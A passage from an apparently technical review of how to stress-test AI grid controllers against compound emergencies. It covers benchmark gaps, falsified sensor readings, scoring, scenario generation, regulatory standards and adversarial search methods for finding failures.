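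Some of the other stress tests are less demanding than their names suggest. On the local grid with 12 devices, voltages stayed within limits on ordinary days even when every device sat idle, so the ordinary test could not distinguish a good controller from no controller. When the limits were narrower, the best controllers broke them in 4.9 of the day's 48 steps, compared with 8.7 for idle devices. But this test only makes the standard stricter, because the grid and the controllers' decisions stay the same. The market task is scored by profit, and the learned bidders' profit rose from about £395,000 to £476,000 a day when demand was higher.

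The microgrid task comes closest to a compound emergency. A heatwave could strain the cooling system and the main grid at the same time, when the data centre most needs its diesel generator. Pan and colleagues define separate tests for cooling stress and reduced backup generation, but they report scores only for ordinary days, when no controller ran short of power or overheated the servers.

### False readings

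The contests gave controllers accurate data about the grid. The ten best teams on each track in 2020 had their controllers simulate an action before taking it, which works well only if the simulation starts from correct data. That data may be wrong in a real emergency, as ERCOT found in 2021.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents for Real-time* *Congestion Management*, took the opposite approach, falsifying the controller's readings and leaving the simulated grid alone. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust but does not set out how to measure this, and they wanted to supply a method. They tested the curriculum agent on the 14-substation grid in 35 runs of up to four weeks, with three kinds of interference:

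- *Random faults.* At each step there is a fixed chance that one reading goes wrong. A fifth of these readings drop to zero, and the rest change by a random factor. A fault lasts half an hour on average.
- *Small deliberate errors.* A program shifts the readings by up to 10%, which standard checks may fail to detect, so that the controller's preferred action looks worse.
- *Learned attacks.* A second AI system, trained to do as much damage as possible, chooses when to interfere and which readings to change.

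To measure robustness, they compared each run with an undisturbed run and recorded how much reward the controller lost, how many of its decisions changed and how long the grid survived. To measure resilience, they recorded how long performance kept falling and how long it then took to recover. They also calculated the area between the disturbed and undisturbed reward curves, which captures both the depth and the length of a decline.

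With a 20% chance of a new random fault at each step, the grid survived about 95% as long as it did without faults. Small deliberate errors also left survival above 90%, but learned attacks cut it to below 30%. The learned attacks changed 53 decisions per 1,000 steps, compared with 34 when a new random fault appeared at every step. They did far more damage with only about 60% more changed decisions, so which decisions change, and when, matters more than how many.

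The random faults overlap. If a new one appears at every step and lasts six steps on average, about six readings are wrong at any moment. But the faults are independent, whereas a broken data link could cut off readings from every sensor in a region at once.

The recovery times are harder to interpret. Performance took between 33 and 44 hours to recover on average, depending on the interference, but the formula counts the time until the highest reward after the low point, even if the controller had returned to normal much earlier. Tjhay and colleagues also measured how long the grid took to return towards its undisturbed state, which averaged 3.7 days under learned attacks and between 1 and 1.6 days under the other kinds of interference.

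Line attacks and false readings both run on Grid2Op, so a tester could combine them. A storm that brings down both a power line and a data link would be a natural first scenario.

### Why benchmarks leave out combinations

Contest organisers want a fair and stable ranking. Marot and colleagues drew the practice weeks and the final test weeks of the 2020 contest from the same statistical distribution, and most of the leading teams held the same positions in both. But if emergencies are rare in that distribution, they will be rare in the test too. More data from the same source may not help. Serré and colleagues supplied 32 years of generated scenarios for training, but a generator can only produce the extremes, and the links between them, that its designers built in.

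Benchmarks also tend to draw disturbances independently of the weather. In the 2021 contest, the opponent cut a line about once a day in every season, far more often than lines fail on a real grid of that size. The contest was still lenient in one respect, because an ice storm can bring down several lines on a day when demand is already high.

Changing one factor at a time makes failures easier to diagnose. If overloads rise after a tester lowers the line limits, the cause is clear, and the developer knows what to fix. A test with five simultaneous stressors may show only that the controller failed. A benchmark can do both, testing each stressor separately to find the cause of a weakness and then combining them to see how much worse the effect becomes.

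Simulation time is a weaker reason than it used to be for not testing emergencies in combination. PowerZooJax has six stress tests for its microgrid. If a tester could switch each one on or off, there would be 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Running each for 50 days, at 288 five-minute steps a day, would take 64 × 50 × 288 = 921,600 steps. At the benchmark's reported speed of about 25,000 steps per second, that would take about 37 seconds. The slower version, which runs on ordinary processors, would need about 13 minutes.

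Training takes much more computing time than this kind of testing. Pan and colleagues note that training and evaluating controllers for another grid benchmark took about 120,000 processor hours. Detailed simulators are slower, especially if they include a gas network as well as a power grid. Fast simulation does not make up for the shortage of data on how stressors depend on each other.

### Two controllers with the same average

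Suppose two controllers each run an invented grid for 100 simulated weeks. Ninety-five weeks are ordinary, and the other five contain a compound emergency so severe that even a perfect controller would have to leave 200 megawatt-hours (MWh) of demand unserved.

Controller A keeps battery power in reserve for emergencies and sometimes disconnects customers unnecessarily, which leaves 20 MWh of demand unmet each week. Controller B uses its batteries freely, so it serves everyone in ordinary weeks but has little in reserve when an emergency begins.

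| Unserved demand (MWh) | Best achievable | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary week | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Each emergency week | 200 | 220 | 600 |
| Average of all 100 weeks | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Median week | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Average of the worst five weeks | 200 | 220 | 600 |

Controllers A and B have the same average, since (95 × 20 + 5 × 220) / 100 and (95 × 0 + 5 × 600) / 100 both equal 30. A leaderboard based on the average would rank them equally, and one based on the median would rank B first. Only the results from the worst weeks show that B leaves almost three times as much demand unserved as A in an emergency.

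This does not prove that A is the better controller. If one real week in a thousand has an emergency, A will leave an average of 20.2 MWh a week unserved and B only 0.6. An operator might still prefer A, because a long blackout in freezing weather can kill people, while a brief interruption on a mild day is mostly a nuisance. The choice depends on how common emergencies are and how quickly the harm grows with the length of an outage. The benchmark should report results for ordinary and emergency weeks separately so that the operator can weigh them.

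### Scoring when some loss is unavoidable

To compare a controller with the best achievable result, a tester can calculate

excess harm = harm under the controller − least harm achievable in the same scenario.

In the example, A's excess is 20 MWh every week. B's is zero in ordinary weeks and 400 MWh in emergencies. Both average 20 MWh, so it is still necessary to look at the worst runs after the subtraction.

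The least achievable harm is usually unknown. A tester can estimate it with an optimisation program that knows in advance everything that will happen, but no real controller has that knowledge, so the comparison is too strict. The tester can instead use the best result any controller has achieved, but this may be too generous. Marot and colleagues say that finding the optimal response in the 2020 contest was almost impossible because there were so many possible actions, and they treat the best controllers as a guide to what the grid can withstand. It is therefore unclear whether the nine unfinished weeks were impossible to survive or every controller missed a solution.

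A common measure of the worst runs is the average of the worst 5%, called the conditional value at risk. It reveals problems that the overall average hides. In the PowerZooJax power plant task, for instance, some of the worst days under the cost-cutting version of PPO had overload totals more than ten times its average. With only 24 test weeks, however, the worst 5% is about one week, so luck in drawing the test weeks could decide the result.

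A score should also include the time from the start of the emergency until every customer has power again. Measuring this requires a simulator that keeps running after customers lose power and a controller that can shed load and restore it. The Grid2Op contests allow neither. If the grid never recovers in a run, the recovery time should be recorded as at least the time from the start of the emergency to the end of the simulation. Leaving these runs out would make a controller that lets the grid collapse in the hardest scenarios appear to recover quickly, because only its easier runs would count.

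## How compound test scenarios are built

Benchmark designers can combine stressors in several ways. Replays and physical simulations start from weather, so cold, wind and demand stay linked as they are in reality. Combinatorial designs start from a list of stressors and written scenarios start from an idea, so someone has to check that the result could really happen.

| Method | Input | Output | Probability? |
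|---|---|---|---|
| Historical replay | Records of weather, demand and outages | Past emergencies on a present or future system | Rough, from the length of the record |
| Statistical sampling | A joint model fitted to those records | Any number of artificial emergencies | Yes, if the model is right |
| Physical simulation | A weather or climate model | Extremes that could have happened but did not | Yes for large ensembles, not directly for boosted ones |
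| Storyline | One event and knowledge of its causes | One detailed emergency | No |
| Combinatorial design | A list of stressors and their levels | A short list of combinations | No |
| Generative or language model | Training data or written instructions | New time series or scenario scripts | Seldom a reliable one |

### Historical replay

A replay applies the weather of a past emergency to the system the controller will manage. The tester picks a period that includes the days before the worst hours, because an emergency may begin with batteries and fuel stocks already low. Old records of wind output reflect the wind farms of their time, so the tester recalculates demand, wind and solar power for the present grid. The tester takes plant outages from records or from a temperature-dependent model. The controller then runs through the whole period, with all the data series aligned in time.

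The demand and outage series need to share a clock. For example, an invented grid has 80 GW of power plants. On 99 days out of 100, demand is 50 GW and outages are 5 GW. On the hundredth day, a freeze raises demand to 70 GW and outages to 20 GW, leaving the grid 10 GW short. If a tester shuffles the two series separately, the high demand usually falls on a day with few outages, when the grid has 5 GW to spare, and the high outages usually fall on a day with low demand, when it has 10 GW to spare. The two coincide on only one day in 10,000. Researchers have shuffled data this way on purpose to check whether power plants fail independently, but a tester who does it by accident removes the emergency from the test.

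Shuffling whole days keeps each day's demand and outages together but breaks up emergencies that last several days. A four-day freeze becomes four separate cold days, and the batteries can recharge in between.

Weather stations don't cover every wind farm and power line, so testers often rely on a reanalysis, a dataset that combines observations with a weather model to fill the gaps. Jamieson, Bell and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Defining the Simulation Scope for Extreme Events*, warn against treating such data as a black box, since wind varies with height and local terrain. They also discuss fragility curves, which give the probability that a component fails at a given wind speed or other hazard level. These curves are convenient but simplify a lot, because wind, snow and ice can act together, and a tower that falls in a moderate storm may have suffered most of its damage in an earlier one.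 They recommend fitting the curve to the same weather dataset that supplies the scenario, so that if the dataset understates gusts, the curve compensates for the error.

Replaying a past emergency on the original system should reproduce the original outcome. If a simulation of the February 2021 storm on the 2021 Texas grid sheds no load, something is wrong with the simulator. Replays cover only storms that have happened, so passing this check doesn't show that the simulator is accurate for storms worse than any on record.

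### Statistical sampling

The tester first draws a set of ranks from a joint model of the stressors, such as the copulas described earlier. The ranks might be 0.995 for cold and 0.98 for still air, which the tester converts into a temperature and a wind speed. These values describe only the peak, but a simulator needs conditions for every hour.

One way to fill in the rest is an autoregressive model, in which each day depends partly on the day before:

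z(t) = φ z(t − 1) + √(1 − φ²) ε(t)

Here z(t) measures how cold day t is, in standard deviations from the seasonal average, and ε(t) is a normally distributed random shock. The constant φ, between 0 and 1, sets how long cold weather persists, and the square root keeps the standard deviation of z(t) at 1. The tester builds a second series for wind and draws correlated shocks for the two series each day, so cold and still air remain linked.

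In a first-order autoregressive model of temperature with φ = 0.8, a day 3 standard deviations colder than average is followed, on average, by days 2.4 and then 1.92 standard deviations colder than average. If the shocks are normal, the model also has no tail dependence between one day and the next. If real freezes persist more when they are most severe, the model will generate too few long emergencies.

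Another way is to scale a real cold spell until its peak matches the sampled values. This keeps a realistic shape but can make the weather physically inconsistent. For example, a freeze scaled to be 5°C colder keeps its original wind and cloud, but a weather pattern that could bring such cold might have quite different wind and cloud.

Sampling can produce thousands of scenarios with little effort and is the most direct way to estimate a failure probability. But the results depend on the fitted model, which is least reliable for the worst combinations.

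### Simulating weather that has not happened

Climate models can supply extremes that are missing from the record. In the UNSEEN method ("unprecedented simulated extremes using ensembles"), researchers run a model many times under the present climate, with slightly different starting conditions, and treat every run as a year that could have happened. Suppose a model simulates each of the past 40 winters 50 times, for a total of 2,000 winters. An emergency with a 1-in-500 chance each winter has about an 8% chance of appearing in the 40-year record, but the simulations should contain about four examples.

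Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017) used the method in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*, after record rain flooded southern England in the winter of 2013–14. They found a 7% chance each winter that at least one month would break the rainfall record for south-east England. When they added other regions of England and Wales, the chance of a record in at least one region rose to 34%. A planner who relied on past rainfall would have had no example of such a winter to use in a test.

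The simulated weather keeps temperature, wind and rain physically consistent, so a tester can feed it into a grid model like a replay. Before doing so, researchers have to check that the runs differ from each other and that the model's ordinary winters resemble observed ones. They can't check the unprecedented winters against observations. For example, a model that makes blocked weather patterns too short will also make freezes too short, however many times it is run.

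Most of those 2,000 winters would be uneventful, so ensemble boosting concentrates computing time on the bad ones. Researchers find an extreme event in a long climate simulation, go back to days or weeks before its peak, make a tiny change to the atmosphere and run the model forward again. They repeat this many times and keep the runs that turn out worse. If they restart too late, the runs barely differ, and if they restart too early, the extreme event doesn't occur in most runs.

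In *Storylines for unprecedented heatwaves based on ensemble boosting*, Fischer, Beyerle and colleagues (2023) used ensemble boosting to produce physically plausible heatwaves hotter than the one that struck the Pacific Northwest in 2021. They also found that Chicago and Paris could have heatwaves far more intense than any observed there. Because the runs start from an event chosen for its severity, the share of runs that reach a given temperature is not the chance of reaching it in a random year, which takes a further calculation to work out.

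AI weather models have greatly reduced the computing needed for large ensembles. These models learn from decades of reanalysis data to predict how the atmosphere changes over the next few hours, and they make longer forecasts by repeating that step. In *Huge Ensembles*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2025) produced 7,424 forecasts from each day of summer 2023, or more than 680,000 in all. Some contained weather four standard deviations from the ensemble average. But all the forecasts started from the weather of a single summer, so they show how that summer could have developed and are a poor substitute for thousands of independent years.

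It is less clear whether such models can produce extremes stronger than those in their training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, with and without strong tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5), then had them forecast real category 5 storms. All versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, but the one trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

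*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about record-breaking weather. The leading physics-based model had smaller errors than three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, for record heat, cold and wind. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the record.

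Newer models may do better, and the cyclone experiment shows how to test them. It also shows that good scores on ordinary weather are no evidence that a model can predict extremes. Until a model has passed such a test, testers can more safely use it to find promising starting conditions, then rerun the worst cases with a physics-based model. They also need to check what the model outputs, since several AI weather models do not predict the sunlight reaching the ground, which a solar-powered grid depends on.

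### Storylines and the argument over probability

A storyline is a single, physically consistent account of how an emergency could unfold. Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) described the use of storylines in climate research in *Storylines: an alternative approach to representing uncertainty in physical aspects of climate change*. They deliberately assign no probability to a storyline in advance and focus on the event's causes and how plausible those causes are.

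A tester building a compound scenario for a grid controller might start with the cold front of February 2021 and add a second front four days later, before gas wells have recovered. In the scenario, ice also brings down a power line and the data link beside it. The tester then works out how each condition affects the next and runs the whole sequence. A meteorologist can say whether two such fronts are possible, and a gas engineer can estimate how quickly the wells would thaw.

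The best argument for leaving out a scenario's probability is that nobody knows it. Two copulas that fit the same thirty years of data can give estimates of how often extremes coincide that differ almost fivefold. Okullo also points out in *Stress Testing Methods to Evaluate the Role of Interregional Transmission* that probabilistic studies can hide exceptional events among thousands of ordinary ones. If a storyline shows that a controller cuts power to gas wells, engineers can fix the fault without first agreeing whether the storm comes every 50 years or every 500.

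The best argument against relying on storylines alone is that money and attention are limited. Protecting a grid against an emergency that comes every 20 years is usually worth more than protecting it against an equally harmful one that comes every 10,000 years, but a storyline alone doesn't show how likely an emergency is. People may also choose the most vivid storyline over the most likely one. Jamieson and colleagues say that risk analysis must include both impact and probability, and that a study covering only impact should be called an "impact assessment".

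Tail probabilities are hard to establish, and simple averages treat one major event as equal to several minor ones. Suppose three minor events each cause an average loss of 10 MWh a year and one major event causes an average loss of 30 MWh a year, so both totals are 30 MWh. Jamieson and colleagues discuss a proposal to raise each event's average loss (its probability times its impact) to a power x. With x = 2, the minor events total 3 × 10² = 300 and the major event comes to 30² = 900.

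This formula's weakness is that it raises the probability to the power x as well as the impact. With x = 2, a 50% chance of losing 60 MWh and a 0.1% chance of losing 30,000 MWh both score 900, because both average 30 MWh. Raising only the impact to the power x gives the first a score of 0.5 × 60² = 1,800 and the second 0.001 × 30,000² = 900,000.

Whether a compound scenario needs a probability depends on the purpose of the test. A plausible storyline is enough to find faults in a controller. Choosing between two expensive remedies, or stating how often the controller will fail, requires an estimate of probability, even if it is only a wide range. Jamieson and colleagues suggest that analysts studying long-term changes in wind could build the scenarios first and attach probabilities afterwards, and the same order would work for storylines.

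### A stress test of the Southwest Power Pool

The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a nonprofit association of power system engineers, developed a method that combines replay, sampling and storylines. *Stress Testing Methods for Evaluating Resilience to Extreme Events* (2026) describes its four steps: choose extreme events, model the grid together with its neighbours, simulate several days in order, and use the results to plan improvements. The case study covers the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), north of Texas, with the power plants and demand expected in 2029.

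ESIG searched 43 years of weather for days when wind, solar or conventional plants would be unusually scarce, or demand unusually high. It set the thresholds at the worst 10% of days. Full data for the whole country existed for only 11 of those years, however, so the study could not use emergencies from the other 32. It chose four periods:

- *Extreme cold*, 11–24 February 2021, with high demand, many plant outages and little wind.
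- *Extreme heat*, 13 July–10 August 2011.
- *A wind drought*, 29 August–18 September 2011, including five consecutive days of very low wind.
- *A compound event*, 31 January–14 February 2010, with cold, weak wind and sun, and a risk of plant outages, none of them at its most extreme.

For each of the four periods, ESIG made 50 variants. It drew plant outages from days with similar temperatures, and wind and solar output from days with similar demand. It also varied maintenance and the links to other grids. It ran every variant with the forecast demand and again with 10% more, for a total of 400 cases. It then ran each case under three assumptions about imports: SPP could import nothing, only the 2,230 MW it had under firm contracts, or whatever its neighbours could spare and the links could carry.

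The table shows how many separate power shortages occurred across the 50 variants, according to ESIG's *Stress Testing the Southwest Power Pool* (2026).

| Event and demand | No imports | Firm imports only | Neighbours modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, forecast demand | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Cold, 10% more demand | 66 | 41 | 3 |
| Heat, forecast demand | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heat, 10% more demand | 150 | 49 | 0 |
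| Wind drought, forecast demand | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind drought, 10% more demand | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| Compound event, either demand | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assumption about imports changed the results more than the choice of weather did. With 10% more demand, the heatwave caused 150 shortages on an isolated grid and none on a connected one. Anyone testing AI controllers also has to choose how much power the grid can import. Even a good controller may have to disconnect customers on an isolated grid, while generous imports may prevent a poor controller's mistakes from causing shortages.

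Which neighbours helped also depended on the event. In the cold, with forecast demand, about two-thirds of the imports came from MISO, to the east. In the heatwave and the wind drought, most came from Texas and the west. A model that gave every neighbour a fixed amount of spare power would miss this.

ESIG concludes that SPP would remain resilient, with almost no shortages once the model includes SPP's neighbours. But in the worst cold case, imports reached 8,233 MW, close to the 8,488 MW that the modelled links could carry in total, and SPP was still up to 1,315 MW short. The model limits the flow between regions but does not track power through individual lines, so it can't show overloads like the ones that made MISO cut SPP's imports in 2021. ESIG lists more detailed power flows as future work, along with falling gas production, wind chill and hurricanes. Because the test omits falling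 gas production, it also leaves out the feedback loop between gas and electricity.

The compound event was the easiest of the four. SPP's reserves never fell below 10% of demand in any variant, because demand was moderate throughout. The screening method was designed to find many simultaneous stressors, but the 2021 cold spell had nearly as many and they were more severe. Counting stressors is therefore a poor way to rank emergencies, and calculating how much power the grid would have left is better.

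The variants may also have weakened some links between stressors. Once temperature and demand are fixed, ESIG draws outages and wind separately, so any further connection between them is lost. Drawing wind from other days with similar demand could break up the five still days that made the wind drought worth testing. In the wind-drought event, SPP needed outside help mainly on a hot day before the wind dropped.

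### Covering arrays

Weather records can't supply scenarios for software faults, lost data links or absent staff. For these, testers can list the stressors and combine them systematically. Suppose there are ten, such as cold, low wind, a failed line, a gas shortage and a lost data link, each at three levels: none, moderate and severe. The number of combinations is

3¹⁰ = 59,049.

If each simulation takes ten minutes, running them all one after another takes 410 days.

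A covering array is a list of test runs in which every pair of levels from two different stressors appears at least once. It is much shorter than the list of all possible combinations. Ten stressors with three levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of levels, so the array has to include 45 × 9 = 405 pairings. Each run covers 45 of them. A standard mathematical construction covers all 405 in 27 runs, which would take four and a half hours, and shorter arrays need only 15 runs.

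The saving comes at a price, which is easiest to see with three stressors that are either absent (0) or present (1):

| Run | Cold | Gas shortage | Lost data link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns contain all four combinations, so these runs cover every pair of stressors. But no run has all three, so a controller that fails only when a gas shortage, a lost data link and cold coincide would pass every run.

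The same happens with ten stressors, which form 120 groups of three. Each group has 27 combinations of levels, for a total of 3,240. Fifteen runs can include at most 15 × 120 = 1,800 combinations, so they miss at least 44%. A tester can include every combination with an 81-run list, which takes 13.5 hours. Groups of four need even longer lists.

Software engineers accept testing only small combinations of conditions because most faults in programs involve few conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) that none of the failures they studied needed more than six conditions to trigger it, and most needed far fewer. It is uncertain whether this holds for a controlled power grid. Programs often fail because of one particular combination of settings, but a grid can fail because many moderate stresses together use up its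 reserves, in which case the total stress matters more than any pair of stresses.

A covering array also doesn't weight combinations by likelihood, and it may include impossible ones, such as a heatwave with ice on the lines. Testers can exclude these with rules, as long as the rules don't also exclude combinations that are merely unfamiliar. The list of factors should also include the order and duration of the stressors. For example, a data link that fails an hour before a power line may be more dangerous than one that fails an hour after.

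An array works best combined with weather-based methods. A tester can choose several real or simulated storms, derive demand and plant failures from the weather, and use the array only for faults that the weather does not determine.

### Scenarios from generative models

A generative model learns the patterns in a set of examples and produces new ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Free Renewable Scenario Generation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained one network to produce artificial wind and solar series and a second to distinguish them from real ones. The first improves until the second can no longer do so reliably. The tester doesn't have to choose a copula or a formula for persistence. But if the training data contain few emergencies, the model has few examples to learn from. AI weather models have the same difficulty with record-breaking storms. Chun and colleagues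 suggest that generative AI could identify emerging patterns of compound risk in floods and droughts.

Language models work from descriptions, so they can combine knowledge from engineering reports, weather and law. They could produce a scenario in which load shedding cuts off a gas plant, even if no training series shows it. In *ChatScene* (2024), Zhang, Xu and Li used a language model to describe dangerous traffic situations and turned the descriptions into code for a driving simulator. The scenarios caused 15% more collisions than those from earlier methods, and training a car's software on some of them reduced its collisions. These results are good evidence that the scenarios were difficult and useful for training, but they don't show that the scenarios were realistic.

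*The Waymo World Model* (2026) describes a system that generates camera and laser-sensor data for scenes Waymo's cars almost never encounter, such as a tornado. The system could help test how the cars handle a flooded street or a closed construction zone, but it would not reproduce the queue of requests that stalled the fleet in the San Francisco blackout.

Whatever the source, a generated scenario has to pass several checks before a controller's failure in it means anything:

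1. Every value should be possible. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and a plant can't exceed its capacity.
2. Conditions should change at a realistic speed. A city doesn't cool by 30°C in an hour.
3. A power-flow calculation should find a workable state before the emergency starts. If the grid has already failed, the controller has nothing to control.
4. Links between stressors should match real data that the generator did not train on, particularly on extreme days.
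5. The scenario should differ from the closest training example, because a near copy adds nothing to a replay.

The fourth check can be too strict. If it rejects everything outside the historical range, it will remove unprecedented emergencies, which are the main reason for generating scenarios. Where possible, the limits should come from physics and the equipment. Experts can judge the remaining cases, but they should ask how each stressor leads to the next, because a language model can write a convincing account of an impossible event.

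### A scenario method in federal rules

American regulators have made one way of building scenarios compulsory. The federal order of June 2023, FERC's Order 896, led to NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*, known as TPL-008-1. It applies to grid planners and contains no test for AI controllers, but its procedure could supply scenarios for one:

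1. Planners in the same weather zone agree on one hot event and one cold event. Each must be among the 20 most extreme three-day average temperatures in at least 40 years of data.
2. They build a model of the future grid for each event and adjust demand, power plants, lines and transfers between regions for the temperature.
3. They build a second version of each model and change at least one of generation, demand or transfers.
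4. They test each version with no further failure, with the loss of one component, and with the loss of two neighbouring circuits on the same structure or a two-pole direct-current line.
5. If the first version can't cope with the temperature alone or with a single loss, they must write a plan to correct it.

Grid planners repeat the assessment at least every five years. NERC's *Extreme Heat and Cold Weather Benchmark Events Example* (2024) explains that NERC supplies only the weather data, so planners must work out the effects on their own grids.

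FERC asked for outages that share a cause, and NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 896 Directives* (2024) includes them in the starting conditions. The planner then removes another component from a grid that has already lost plants to the cold, so the test combines cold, high demand, lost generation and a failed line. This improves on the N-1 criterion. The quality of the test depends on how many plants the planner assumes the cold has disabled, and in 2021 owners' stated temperature limits were a poor guide to that number.

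Planners also have a lot of freedom in choosing the event. Twenty separate events in 40 years would average one every two years, so a planner could meet the rule with fairly ordinary cold. A long freeze can fill several of the 20 places, which makes the rule stricter in some zones than in others. Because the ranking uses only temperature, a slightly milder spell with ice and no wind may not qualify even if it strains the grid more.

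The events last three days, but one required study examines a single moment and the other follows a disturbance from start to finish, so neither would show batteries running down or gas supplies shrinking from one day to the next. ESIG's method covers several days, and ESIG suggests using it alongside the required studies.

The standard assigns no probabilities. FERC had asked NERC to consider them, but the drafting team found that outages differed in each past event and that it had too little data to model the connections. The team deferred the idea until methods mature, though research on plant failures in PJM and New York shows that analysts can already partly estimate these connections.

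Planners have few obligations when the grid fails a test of the more severe combinations. If it can't withstand the loss of two circuits, or fails in the second version of the model, they only have to consider possible remedies, and only when the failure could spread. After a single loss, they may even plan to disconnect customers, provided they document the alternatives.

Climate change is another gap, because NERC drew the first events from the weather of 1980 to 2022. FERC (2025) approved the standard and said it expects NERC to add projections of future weather. The standard took effect in the United States on 1 April 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), but its requirements phase in over five years. Ontario has also adopted it. According to IESO's *Ontario Enforcement Dates for TPL-008-1*, the requirement for planners there to choose their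 events applies from July 2028, and the requirement to run the studies applies from July 2030.

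## How search algorithms find combinations that break a controller

In adversarial search, an algorithm uses the result of each test run to choose the next one, and continues until the controller fails or the computing time runs out. This can take far fewer runs than random sampling when only a combination of stressors causes a failure. But the failures it finds may be ones that would never happen in practice.

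The tester first decides what the algorithm may change during a run, such as the hourly temperature, the minute when a line fails and the errors in the controller's readings. A full set of these choices is a disturbance sequence, x. The simulator runs the controller under x and returns a safety margin, m(x), which is negative if the controller fails. The search problem is then

minimise m(x) over all disturbance sequences x that the tester allows.

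The algorithm needs only the simulator's output, so it can test a controller whose inner workings are secret or too complicated to analyse. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

### Turning a requirement into a margin

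Suppose a grid's frequency f must never fall below 59.3 Hz. The margin is the smallest gap between the frequency and that limit at any time t during the run:

m = min over t of [f(t) − 59.3]

On the night of 15 February 2021, the Texas grid's frequency came within a few thousandths of a hertz of the limit. A pass-or-fail score would rate that night the same as an uneventful day. Measuring the margin instead lets an algorithm compare how close two passing runs came to the limit.

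Requirements about duration need one more step. Many Texas power plants disconnect if the frequency stays below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes, so the frequency must reach 59.4 Hz at least once in every nine-minute window:

m = min over t of { max over s from t to t + 9 minutes of [f(s) − 59.4] }

The inner part takes the highest frequency in each window, and the outer part picks the worst window. A tester could also measure this margin in time. The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, which left 4 minutes and 37 seconds to spare.

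If a controller has to meet two requirements at once, its overall margin is usually the smaller of the two individual margins, which causes trouble when the units differ. Suppose the frequency is 0.5 Hz above its limit and a power line is 20 MW below its own. The smaller number is 0.5, so the line has no influence on the search until it is within half a megawatt of overloading. It helps to divide each margin by a typical value. If the typical values are 0.7 Hz and 100 MW, the margins become 0.71 and 0.20, and the search concentrates on the line. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes another solution, used by a tool called ForeSee. The tool computes numerical margins for some parts of a requirement, treats the rest as true or false, and searches for the best way to assign parts to the two groups.

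### The cross-entropy method, run by hand

The cross-entropy method starts with a probability distribution over disturbances and shifts it towards failure, one batch of runs at a time. In simplified form:

```
choose a starting mean and spread for each stressor
repeat:
    draw 6 disturbances from the current distribution
    simulate each one and compute its margin
    if any margin is below 0, report that disturbance and stop
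    keep the 2 disturbances with the lowest margins
    new mean   = average of those 2
    new spread = standard deviation of those 2, but at least 1
```

The invented grid has 10 GW of spare capacity. Plant losses (a) and extra demand (b) can each range from 0 to 8 GW, so neither alone can use up the spare capacity. The margin is m = 10 − a − b. The table shows one possible search, with draws rounded to whole numbers.

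| Round | Mean of (a, b) | Spread | Disturbances drawn, with their margins | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | 2 | (1, 3): 6; (4, 3): 3; (2, 0): 8; (2, 5): 3; (0, 1): 9; (3, 1): 6 | (4, 3) and (2, 5) |
| 2 | (3, 4) | 1 | (3, 4): 3; (4, 5): 1; (2, 4): 4; (5, 4): 1; (3, 3): 4; (2, 5): 3 | (4, 5) and (5, 4) |
| 3 | (4.5, 4.5) | 1 | (4, 5): 1; (5, 4): 1; (3, 4): 3; (5, 5): 0; (4, 3): 3; (6, 5): −1 | Failure at (6, 5) |

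The search finds a failure within 18 runs. Fewer than 2% of draws from the starting distribution cause a shortage, so random sampling would need more than 50 runs on average. The search's advantage over random sampling grows as failures become rarer.

### Other search methods

*Bayesian optimisation* suits slow simulators, such as one that covers both a gas network and a power grid. After each run, the algorithm fits a statistical model to all the margins so far. The model predicts the margin for every untested disturbance and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The algorithm then simulates a disturbance with a low predicted margin or high uncertainty. On the invented grid, three runs might give margins of 10 with no stressors, 2 with only the largest plant loss and 2 with only the largest extra demand. A model in which the effects add up would predict −6 for both together, and a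 fourth run would confirm it. The method works less well with hundreds of variables, because a few dozen runs leave most combinations far from any tested point.

*Tree search* builds up a disturbance sequence one time step at a time. Each branch of the tree is a possible next disturbance, and the algorithm keeps returning to branches that have led to good results, meaning low margins. It also has to try neglected branches occasionally, so it picks the branch with the highest value of

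Q + c √(ln N / n),

where Q is the branch's average result so far, n is how often the algorithm has tried the branch, N is the total number of visits to that point in the tree, and c controls how much it explores. Suppose that after 100 visits, one branch has an average of −2 from 90 tries and another has −3 from 10 tries. With c = 3, their scores are −1.3 and −1.0, so the algorithm tries the second branch again despite its worse average.

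*Reinforcement learning* can train a second AI system as the tester. This system observes the simulation, chooses the next disturbance and earns a reward when the controller comes closer to failing. It can respond to what the controller does, for instance by cutting a line just after the batteries run down. Training it usually takes many simulation runs.

Researchers have also used evolutionary algorithms, simulated annealing and path planning, according to *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025).

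### When single stressors give no warning

The search on the invented grid worked because every extra gigawatt lowered the margin. Suppose the tester had measured unserved demand instead:

m = −max(0, a + b − 10)

All six margins in the first round would then be zero. The algorithm could not rank (4, 3) above (0, 1), so it would keep two disturbances at random and find a failure only by luck.

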